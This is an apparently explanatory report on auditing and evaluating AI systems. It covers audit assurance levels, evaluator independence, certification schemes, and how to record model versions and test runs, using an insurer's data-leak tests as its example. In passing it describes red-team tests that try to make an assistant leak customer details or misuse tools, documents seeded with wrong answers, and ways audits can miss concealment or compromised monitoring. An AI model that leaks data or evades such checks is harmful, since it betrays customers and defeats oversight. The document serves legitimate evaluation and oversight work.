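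More specific rules exist in standards such as STREAM, which covers how evaluations are reported, and AEF-1, which covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work. A developer that wants METR's results to be repeatable should negotiate an agreement on this before the work begins. It could require METR to identify the exact model snapshot, keep its prompts and analysis code for a fixed period, and give another qualified assessor access to them under the same confidentiality terms.

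## Choosing an outside audit or a certificate

METR works with only a few companies, so most organisations that want an outside examination will have to pay for one. Before paying, the insurer should write down the exact claim it wants to support, because each of these needs different evidence:

- **"Our assistant protects customers' details."** Someone has to test a named version of the assistant, or audit the records of such a test.
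- **"We manage our AI systems responsibly."** A management-system certificate can support this, even if the certifier never uses the assistant.
- **"A competent firm tested our assistant."** The firm's accreditation helps here, provided that it covers this kind of test.
- **"The company behind our model keeps its safety promises."** This needs an audit of the developer, which the insurer can ask for but cannot order.

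### The January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for auditing developers. It defines such an audit as rigorous third-party work in which the auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks rely on deep, secure access to non-public information, so testing the public product would not be enough.

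Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched an auditing institute called AVERI at the same time, Fortune reported. Some co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems. Their interest in the growth of auditing is a reason to be more cautious about their case for demand than about their account of what auditors can't detect.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might test the flagship model but not a riskier internal one, or test settings that differ from those in use. Components that are safe separately might be dangerous together, for instance when a model gains access to tools. The public product might also be secure while the servers that store the model are not.

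They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far to trust an audit. The costs below are their estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Access and evidence | What it can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1**, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several model versions; written reasoning; company statements; some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; deliberate concealment | Achievable |
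| **AAL-2**, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| **AAL-3**, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
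| **AAL-4**, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. The auditor would typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability.

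At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations and uses statistical signatures of the model's behaviour to check that the audited model is the one customers are using. Nobody did this for the insurer in March. AAL-2 also requires the developer to have kept its test logs and decision records.

The two highest levels are meant to deal with dishonesty as well as error. At AAL-3, the auditor can follow major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company must fund the audit. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to convince a party that expects the company to cheat, such as a rival government.

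In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in current practice, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples of that level. METR's later study of research acceleration at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews, but it dealt with only one question, so it does not show that anyone has completed an AAL-2 audit of a developer's safety practices.

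The proposal is stricter about reproducibility than METR's or IMDA's documents. An auditor should record its procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning well enough for another auditor to reproduce the approach and verify the results. The auditor should also consider registering its questions, metrics and pass marks before testing. Techniques unique to the auditor are exempt. This exemption protects secret test questions, but it could make the most important test impossible to repeat unless a second auditor can see it in confidence.

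The proposal does not cover companies that only deploy other companies' models, so the insurer could not buy one of these audits for itself. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it uses.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want each finding to apply to a defined service. The finding should list the service's version, components, permitted uses, users, data and controls, along with anything the evaluator did not examine. It should not transfer automatically to another customer base or setting, and an updated model needs a new review.

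This second approach fits the insurer's privacy claim better. Whether the assistant leaks details depends partly on the insurer's filters and on which files the assistant can read, and the developer's auditor would see neither. An audit of the developer would be more useful for judging whether the developer tracks its updates properly.

Audits will soon be mandatory for some developers. Kalkar and colleagues report that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have their catastrophic-risk assessments independently audited every year from 2028. The law goes further than the California and New York laws on frontier models. A federal bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months.

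### How much access an evaluator needs

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels to fill the gap:

- **AL1:** the evaluator can query the model and read its outputs, but gets minimal information about it. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
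- **AL2:** the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings and gets substantial information. This might suit a model with significantly greater abilities.
- **AL3:** the evaluator gets full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information. This might suit a dramatic increase in abilities, or a release that depends on the evaluation.

These access levels are easy to confuse with the assurance levels. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model for three days could learn a lot about that model but almost nothing about the company.

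Deeper access can make a test much more sensitive. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only read outputs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it in 1,000 attempts (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). A tester who can read log-probabilities, which show the model's probability for each possible next piece of text, can calculate the chance of that answer directly, but still has to know which wording to look for.

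The time an evaluator gets also matters. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluators have had more than 20 business days. An evaluator with only a few days may be unable to fix a faulty test and rerun it.

They also recommend keeping a model available to evaluators after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the original test.

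The usual objection to deeper access is that it puts the developer's secrets at risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined this problem for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. They list seven risks:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its abilities;
- manipulation of the model;
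- ways around its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of information;
- stolen login details;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

METR's two security incidents in 2026 involved stolen login details and accidental exposure.

Hurel and colleagues rate each risk for six kinds of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure, and match the risks to technical, procedural and contractual safeguards. Evaluators should get only the access they need, for a limited time. The ratings come from three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all, so they are informed judgments rather than measured rates of theft. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project, but the researchers argue for making access workable rather than withholding it.

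An evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret. If the developer sees them, it could train the model to answer them, and later scores would mean little. Secure enclaves, which are isolated computing environments, could protect both sides' secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried this, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in real use.

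The insurer's problem is simpler. It controls the output filter and the search logs, so it can let its tester switch off the filter and read the logs. It needs the developer's permission only for access to the model's internals.

### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason not to upset it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, addresses this and other problems in its December 2025 standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist.

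To protect independence, AEF-1 rules out payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It calls for evaluators to have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" and to choose their own methods and criteria for success. Its transparency provisions cover the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and restrictions on publication.

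A developer has no legal duty to follow AEF-1, but an evaluator can write it into a contract. The insurer could also write it into the contract with its own tester and add a clause on how long the tester keeps transcripts.

The AI Evaluator Forum organised an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), after several AI companies called for evaluators to work inside frontier developers. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, access like that of senior staff, protection from retaliation and no other significant business with the developers. Companies could redact text only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security and privacy. The letter cites METR's Frontier Risk Report as an early use of AEF-1.

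The companies have not fully accepted these terms. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* describes negotiations over editorial restrictions, relaying a Reuters investigation from October 2026. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from its new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information. A company can be justified in removing a trade secret from a report, but a general right of approval also lets it block an embarrassing conclusion.

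Critics also doubt the independence of the evaluators themselves. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry and to charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and he advised Transluce when it was starting. The Forum's letter also lists him as a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs a certification scheme. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field and don't show that anyone changed a finding, but a buyer should know about them.

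Bak-Coleman (2026) examines AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. AEF-1's employment check reportedly misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly prohibit control by one, and an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation firm, and gets a generous job offer from her while he is evaluating his former company.

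The Forum could close most of these gaps by adding questions to its checklist, but no disclosure form can remove the evaluator's hope of being invited back. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the same problem and recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that no client provide too much of an audit firm's income. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15%, but it may have to be higher for frontier AI because there are few possible clients.

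Someone also has to check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who would check those doing the independent assessments in the White House accord. The question is fair, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if companies had to use accredited assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with the power to inspect audits and withdraw credentials.

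US states have started to build smaller versions. Under California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, a state agency will designate verification organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law doesn't require any company to use one. A companion bill requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has created a pilot programme for up to five verification organisations.

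### What the certificates examine

To certify an organisation against **ISO/IEC 42001**, the management-system standard, a certifier first reviews the organisation's documents, then visits or interviews staff to check whether staff follow them. Typical evidence includes the AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audit reports and minutes of management reviews. The standard's optional controls include checking AI systems before use and keeping event logs, so the certifier may ask to see test plans and results, but it doesn't have to test any AI system itself.

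The certifier also works from samples. If the insurer had 40 AI systems and the certifier picked five at random to examine closely, the assistant would have only a one in eight chance of being included. A sensible certifier would give priority to risky systems, but the certificate alone doesn't show which systems the certifier chose, though the insurer's customers could ask.

**ISO/IEC 42006** is a standard for certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as the knowledge auditors need, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. An accreditation body can use 42006 to judge whether a certifier is fit to issue 42001 certificates. A company that uses AI can't obtain a 42006 certificate for its product.

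In 2025 UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, was developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1. Its assessors watched certifiers at work in the UK, the US, China and India. The first seven applicants, including BSI, LRQA and Schellman, were close to completing the process. A company can advertise a 42001 certificate from an unaccredited certifier, so buyers should check the certifier's current status with the accreditation body.

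**AIUC-1** is a scheme for AI agents from AIUC, a company that also works on insurance for them. It combines a review of policies and safeguards with technical tests of the agent, such as attempts to extract data or make it misuse its tools. The examiner therefore needs written policies, test results and evidence of how the agent is configured. Brundage and colleagues, who include AIUC staff, expect insurers to use such schemes to offer better terms to safer businesses. An insurer that loses money when it misjudges an agent has a good reason to want honest tests, but it also has an interest in selling insurance.

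AIUC-1 matches the claim the insurer wants to make about its refund agent more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The insurer should still check which version of the agent the examiner tested and which refund tools were switched on.

**CREST**, a not-for-profit cybersecurity industry body, accredits security testing firms. Its 2026 accreditation covers a firm's competence, so the relevant records are the firm's procedures, methods and staff qualifications. Like Singapore's tester accreditation, it is not evidence that a client's product is secure. It is useful for choosing a tester if the accredited service covers attacks on AI systems as well as ordinary networks.

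| Scheme | What the examiner assesses | Does the examiner test the AI system? | Records to expect in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Not required | Policies, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, some system test files |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The body that issues 42001 certificates | No | Auditors' qualifications and past audit files; the assessor may also watch an audit |
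| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the safeguards around it | Yes | Test results, configuration, policies and evidence that safeguards work |
| CREST | A security-testing firm | No, though the firm tests its clients' systems | Testing methods, procedures and staff qualifications |

None of these certificates replaces the March test record. If the insurer only needs to prove that its assistant refused 98 of 100 attempts, it could pay a competent firm to repeat the test and publish the report, including the version tested and the failures. A client would probably learn more from that report than from a certification logo.

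### The case against certifying early

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three things the government could support to improve the quality of AI assurance: professional certification or registration for individual assessors, certification for particular methods such as bias audits, and accreditation for assurance firms. The government decided that it was too early to rely on certification. The roadmap does not cover certification of AI products.

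The government chose to start with individuals. A professional scheme could show that assessors have the right skills, but the training courses and agreed skills it needs don't fully exist yet, so even here the government began with a code of ethics and a skills framework. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* explains that the computing institute BCS was leading the work on professionalisation by June 2026.

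Certifying methods would make services more consistent and could help British firms sell abroad. However, many of the underlying standards are new and little used, and the UK government worried that a certificate might imply that experts agree when they do not. It also cited a finding by the World Privacy Forum that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A firm that had just paid for certification would be reluctant to abandon a bad metric.

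Accrediting assurance firms is also difficult because their services vary so much that it is hard to write one set of requirements for all of them. The government thought accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible form in the near term. That makes sense administratively, but the easiest certificate to offer then doesn't show how well an AI system behaves.

The main reply to these concerns is that waiting also does harm. Brundage and colleagues point out that US law required approval of new medicines only after a toxic drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. They also suggest keeping the goals of an audit fixed while allowing its methods to change. This works better for an audit, whose report can explain a method's weaknesses, than for a certificate that only records a pass. A narrow audit report is the safer choice where measures are still poor.

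Cost is a stronger objection for small firms. The UK government cites the Common Criteria, an older scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms dropped out because of the expense. If a small company's AI supplier updates its model every few weeks, a certificate might be out of date by the time the company receives it.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that many systems don't need an outside examination. The same model might need one when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails, and the developer's own tests can sometimes be enough. By that reasoning, the insurer could test its answers about office opening hours itself and pay for an outside test for data leaks and refunds.

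False assurance is harder to prevent. The public often believes that a financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. Similarly, customers can mistake a management-system logo for a product certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A statement of the assurance level and exclusions helps only those who read it, so the insurer should put the scope and any tested version next to the logo.

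The objection about money has the most historical support. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed the risk of auditors depending on a few large clients. A fixed fee removes the direct reward for a favorable result, but the auditor still wants to be hired next year.

Tech Policy Press describes an alternative in which frontier companies would pay into a common fund for assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund. The companies could still influence who examined them unless someone outside the industry chose the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate clearinghouse that would provide accreditation and funding.

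Neither arrangement would necessarily give assessors the right to enter a company. METR takes no money from AI developers, yet it has accepted vetoes and redactions in return for access. To be independent, assessors of frontier developers probably need both a separate source of money and a law that guarantees access. The insurer can also agree by contract to pay the full fee in advance, give up any right to approve the findings, and let the tester publish a failed result.

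## Recording the system version and the test run

An outside tester can check only what somebody wrote down, and much of that must be written before the first test case runs. The record starts with a manifest, a file that lists the exact version of every component used in the test. The rest covers the run itself, including the plan and every failed attempt.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) gives the most practical current instructions. NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Singapore. It wrote the guidance for outside evaluators who run automated tests of what a model can do. The guidance excludes red teaming and tests of agents, so it doesn't formally cover the insurer's attempts to extract customers' details, but its advice on records works for those attempts too.

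### What goes into the manifest

The insurer's manifest for its March test might look like this:

```yaml
test: customer-data leaks, 10 March 2026
model:
  name requested: example-large
  name returned: example-large
  fixed version offered: no
  provider: developer's own service, EU region
  first and last call: 09:02 and 11:47 UTC
instructions: service-prompt-v14.txt
scaffold: assistant-app, commit 7c1e9a4
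tools and permissions: customer lookup, read-only, 12 test accounts
filters: privacy filter 3.2, blocks at 0.80
retrieval data: policy documents as of 8 March 2026
sampling: temperature 0.2, at most 600 tokens per answer
test set: leak-attempts v1.0.0, 100 cases
judge: example-judge-2026-01-15, prompt judge-v3.txt
environment: container image test-env-2026-03-01, Python 3.12.3
assistant's internet access: off
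```

The model entry needs the most care. A name such as "example-large" is often only a label that the developer can attach to a new model at any time. A dated identifier is better if the developer promises not to change the model behind it. If the model's files are public, the insurer can record the exact revision it downloaded and hashes of the files.

The provider matters because several companies may offer the same model, and NAAIMES warns that their versions can differ materially in ability. One provider might accept only shorter inputs, or store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money.

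The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it use tools and work through several steps. Its commit identifies one exact state of the code. The insurer should save the system instructions and the judge's prompt as complete files, because no one could repeat the test from a description such as "told the assistant to protect privacy". It also needs to record the filter's version and cut-off, since raising the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 could let more leaks through without any change to the software.

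Sampling settings affect how the model chooses its words. A temperature of zero in the manifest means that most of the deliberate randomness was removed, but NAAIMES notes that answers can still vary between runs, for example because of how the provider groups requests for processing.

Test sets change as well. NAAIMES suggests three-part version numbers such as v1.0.0, in which the first number changes after a major redesign, the second after an addition or adjustment and the third after a bug fix. If the insurer replaces ten weak attacks with stronger ones, readers can see from the new version number that scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

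The judge needs a fixed version for the same reason the model does. If the insurer uses a hosted judge and its developer updates it, the same transcripts could get different scores.

### When a hosted model has no fixed version

The insurer should first ask the developer for a dated version, which may exist even if the default name is undated. If there isn't one, it can still collect evidence about what it tested:

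1. Save the time of every call, the model name requested and any identifier in the response.
2. Save the developer's release notes as they stood on the day.
3. Ask the developer to confirm in writing which version answered during those hours, and whether it changed during the test.
4. Put a fixed set of reference questions to the model before and after the test, and again at regular intervals.

The reference questions can reveal a change that the developer didn't announce. Suppose an update alters the answers to 5% of the questions a customer might ask. A set of 30 randomly chosen reference questions would miss the change about 21% of the time (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21), and a set of 100 would miss it less than 1% of the time. The insurer should ask each question several times at the start to learn how much the answers vary without an update. Unchanged answers don't prove that the model is the same,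 since an update might affect only questions of a kind not in the set.

NAAIMES recommends running a few test questions before the main test, comparing the results with the developer's published scores, and investigating any large gap. This can reveal a badly configured service.

If the version is still unknown, the insurer should narrow its claim to what the record can support, such as "The assistant refused 98 of 100 attempts on 10 March 2026, between 09:02 and 11:47." If it needs the stronger claim that "our assistant refuses 98% of attempts", which the record can't support, it could switch to a model with a fixed version or one whose files it can keep.

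### What gets lost without a full manifest

In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) tested three models with public files to find out whether AI agents solve problems or merely find the answers. They recorded the versions of Python and the main software packages, the type of graphics processor, the random seed, the step limit and the full prompt. They also checked the hashes of all 12 results files behind their report.

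But their saved configurations identify the models only by name, and they admit that they did not keep a fixed revision for every model. They therefore warn against concluding from the names alone that another team has exactly the same model. Someone who downloads the models today may well get identical files, but can't show that they are identical. This was avoidable, because recording a public model's revision takes one line.

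Software can fill in part of the manifest automatically. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) extends this into an AI bill of materials, which also records components that load while the program is running. The paper's system takes snapshots at the start, partway through and just before the program writes its output.

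They reran data-analysis jobs and compared their system with three older tools. The jobs included anonymising data and training simple statistical models.

| Tool | What it saves | Identical output, byte for byte | Output within tolerance | Software environment matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials | Components before and during the run | 96.4% | 98.6% | 100% |
| ReproZip | Files and a snapshot of the environment | 72.1% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
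| SciUnit | Checks on individual units of work | 68.5% | 91.2% | 71.4% |
| ProvStore | Descriptive metadata only | 22.6% | 57.8% | 18.3% |

ReproZip restored almost 95% of the environment, yet more than a quarter of the outputs were not identical, so a few missing components can evidently change many of the outputs. ProvStore's low figures suggest that a description of a run is a poor substitute for the software itself, although ProvStore's designers never meant it to rebuild environments.

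Radanliev and colleagues tested their own system on the kind of work they built it for, so its lead over the others may be smaller on other work. None of the jobs involved a language model. The tolerance for machine-learning results was 0.000001, which makes sense for a statistical calculation but not for a chat assistant's answers. A bill of materials could list everything in the insurer's own software, but not what was on the developer's servers, where the April update took place.

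### The plan

Before the run, the insurer should write down:

- the claim it wants to test;
- the test cases and how many times it will run each one;
- the pass mark, and how it will combine repeated answers to the same case;
- how it will treat errors, and which cases it may exclude;
- who may overrule a score, and on what grounds.

NAAIMES considers it best practice to go further and have the experiments, and even a draft of the results report, reviewed and approved before anyone sets up the model. Writing the draft with blanks for the numbers is a good way to check whether the test can answer the question it is meant to answer.

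The plan also has to keep practice cases apart from the final test. If the insurer adjusts its filter until the assistant passes 100 known attacks, the final score on those attacks mostly shows that the adjustments worked on them. NAAIMES suggests using a handful of cases for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with no overlap. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since what matters is having enough cases in each group. The advice is for evaluators who tune prompts to bring out a model's abilities, but a company tuning its own safeguards runs the same risk. Under this rule, the insurer would need about 330 to 500 attacks in total to have 100 fresh ones for the final test.

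### The run, including the attempts that failed

The record should include every test run, because discarding some of them can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose the assistant refuses 93% of attacks on average and must refuse at least 95 out of 100 to pass. If the outcomes are independent, it has about a 29% chance of passing a single run. If the insurer runs the test three times and reports only the best score, the chance rises to about 64%. An auditor who sees one passing log cannot tell whether it came from a single run or was the best of three.

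The record should also include abandoned runs and the reason each was stopped. A network failure is a good reason to stop a run, but poor early results, such as six leaks in the first 40 cases, are not. NAAIMES recommends labelling each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test, and recording which settings the evaluators tried, which they discarded and why. The labels are most convincing if the evaluators add them before they see the scores.

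For each case, the insurer should keep the full transcript and the score. NAAIMES also calls for the judge model's logs. These show what the judge received and how it replied, so a reviewer can tell whether the assistant or the judge caused a strange score. A person should score a representative sample of the same answers as a check on the judge.

Errors need a separate category. Suppose the assistant refuses 86 attacks, leaks details in 4 and times out in 10. It scores 96% and passes if the insurer counts the timeouts as refusals. It also passes if the insurer excludes them, with 86 out of 90, or 95.6%, but it fails with 86% if the insurer counts them as failures. Any of these rules might be defensible, but the insurer has to choose one before the run and report the number of timeouts.

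Luo and Peng set a good example by reporting how often they forced a final answer instead of filtering out those runs. In their main experiment, they forced an answer in 5.25% of the runs by Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, and 0.19% of the runs by the largest. Readers can therefore ask how much of the smaller model's lower score came from trouble following the format.

A reviewer sometimes needs to overrule a judge, for instance when it mistakes an invented policy number for a real one. The insurer should then keep both scores, as ISO/IEC 17025 requires for amended records, and add the reviewer's reason. The reviewer should also check some of the scores that helped the assistant, because otherwise the corrections will all raise the assistant's score.

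### How Inspect stores a test

A testing tool can write much of this record automatically. Inspect's *Log Files* explains how an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute does it. Each log has several main parts:

- `status` shows whether the run finished;
- `eval` identifies the task, the model and the time of creation;
- `plan` lists the steps the software followed and the model's settings;
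- `samples` contains each case, with its input, output, target answer and score;
- `results` and `stats` give the overall scores and the amount of text processed;
- `error` explains why a run failed.

The `plan` field describes how the software ran the test. The insurer still has to write its own plan that sets the pass mark and the rules for exclusions.

Inspect writes a log even when a run crashes or someone stops it. Retrying creates a new log file with the same task identifier and keeps the old one, so an auditor can connect the two. The retry reuses answers from the first attempt where it can. If the developer updates the model between the two attempts, a single score may combine answers from both versions. The insurer should check the dates of both logs or rerun the whole test.

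When a reviewer changes a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and can store the reviewer's name and reason. Inspect also has separate commands to exclude finished cases from the overall score and to score them as empty attempts. An empty attempt normally earns nothing in a test of ability, but it might count as a success in a leak test because an empty answer reveals no secrets. The insurer therefore needs to check how its scoring rule treats empty attempts.

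By default, Inspect saves the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. When testing a hosted model, the insurer should switch on full logging if the developer's responses include a model identifier, because the identifier could change partway through the test.

The tool can also export a run's settings to a file that another team can use to start the same test. The file restores the task, the settings and the model's name, but if the model has changed under the same name, it can't restore the old version. It also doesn't automatically include the insurer's filters or policy documents, which are outside the testing tool. The insurer can link its manifest to the log by putting the manifest's name in the log's metadata.

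### Shared formats and NIST's draft guidance

A common log format lets an auditor open the files without the company's own software. Inspect can print a formal description of its format for other programs to follow. Transluce's *Inspect* explains how to import the logs into Docent, Transluce's tool for examining transcripts. An auditor could use Docent to search the insurer's logs without rerunning the test.

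A format for agents would need to cover more than the test. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype registry in which every agent has a standard manifest, including its permissions and dependencies. Each piece of evidence about an agent is tied to one version, and a separate append-only log shows when an agent was replaced or withdrawn. The registry would supply the link between scores and versions that is missing from AI Verify's deployment check. So far the researchers have reported early results on finding suitable agents, but not on repeating tests of them.

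A shared format can't ensure that people fill it in well. For example, software would accept the "model" field from two companies even if one entered a dated version and the other entered a label that has since been reassigned to a different model.

In early 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, and took comments until 31 March. Adopting the practices is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

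The draft's first two practices, defining the objective and choosing benchmarks that meet it, come before the test. An evaluator who follows them has a written reason for using each test set, and an auditor can compare that reason with the company's eventual claim. For example, a benchmark of general knowledge of privacy law would be weak evidence that the insurer's assistant keeps information confidential.

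NAAIMES built its guidance on this draft and uses it to separate two kinds of comparability. Evaluators should always score different models by the same rules. They may give each model a different prompt if they want to measure its best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. The record then has to include each model's prompt, or a reader could credit a model for a higher score that came from its prompt.

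The draft concentrates on abilities, although it says many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is not enough and that NIST should also treat reliability as a main objective. The insurer has good reason to agree, because its assistant could protect a customer's details on nine attempts and still reveal them on the tenth.

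In a companion report, AI 800-3, NIST analysed the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that a more detailed statistical model often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Such methods need the result for each question, so a company that keeps only its average score can't use them later.

### Why live internet access makes a run hard to repeat

Nobody can fully recreate the test conditions of an agent with live internet access, because search results change, pages disappear and some sites block automated visitors. Someone may also publish the answers. NAAIMES warns that models sometimes search for benchmark answers online, and recommends switching off internet access unless the test needs it.

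Luo and Peng's experiment shows how much a single page can affect an agent's answers. They used 135 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and gave the agents four ways of looking up information. Each agent answered with the normal documents, with the correct answer added to a document, and with a wrong answer added in the same place.

The same Llama-3.1-8B model answered 53.0% of questions correctly with the normal documents, 70.9% with the correct answer added and 45.0% with a wrong answer added. If a page with the answers appeared on the live internet between two test runs, the second score could rise by a similar amount, and a reader might credit the rise to a better model.

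Access to the correct answer also distorted comparisons between models. The larger of two Qwen models led by 5.0 percentage points under normal conditions, but the lead disappeared when both could find the answer. Luo and Peng used a fixed collection of documents, so their figures show how large the effect can be but not how often it occurs on the real internet.

The researchers also tried to detect copied answers by looking for a single document that matched both the question and the agent's answer. This worked well when one document contained the whole answer, but failed when the researchers split the answer between two documents. An evaluator should save everything the agent opened, in order, because the pages that look suspicious may not be the ones the answer came from.

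Live access can harm other people too, for instance if an agent places a test order with a real shop. Offline tests avoid this risk and should also be easier to repeat.

Testing on saved copies is less realistic, because an agent that copes with saved copies of 50 websites may still fail on a page it has never seen. If a test has to use the live internet, the evaluator can save each request and response with its time, so that others can check the score even though they can't repeat the run. The insurer's refund agent doesn't need the internet, so the insurer can test it on a copy of the payment system with invented customers and reset that copy to the same state before each run.

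### STREAM and what published reports leave out

Outsiders usually see a developer's report but not the files behind it. In the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria, in six groups, for reports on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Two of the co-authors work at METR.

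| Group | Number of criteria | What the report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat in question; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; an example question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions; origin and quality of the answer key; for human graders, their background, method and agreement; for a judge model, its identity, prompt and agreement with other graders |
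| Drawing out the model's abilities | 3 | Exact model versions; active safeguards; prompting and other techniques |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they performed and how the test drew out their best work; or the reason for having none, and another point of comparison |
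| Interpretation | 5 | Overall conclusion; results that would have disproved it; expected near-term progress; time for review before release; notable disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise.

A developer earns credit for the model version only if it says which of the tested versions, if any, was identical to the released one, and whether its safeguards were on. If the developer tested only earlier versions, it must also estimate how their abilities differ from the released model's to earn full credit. OpenAI would have needed such an estimate for the outside tests of GPT-4 in 2023, because the testers never had the final version. In a sample answer about an invented system, McCaslin and colleagues identify each version by a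 timestamp accurate to the second.

A developer can leave out dangerous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. Readers then have to trust the third party's reading of the evidence, but they know that someone outside the company has seen it.

STREAM assesses only how well a test is reported, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and earn full marks. The report would still be useful, because a reader who knows how the test worked can see that it was poor.

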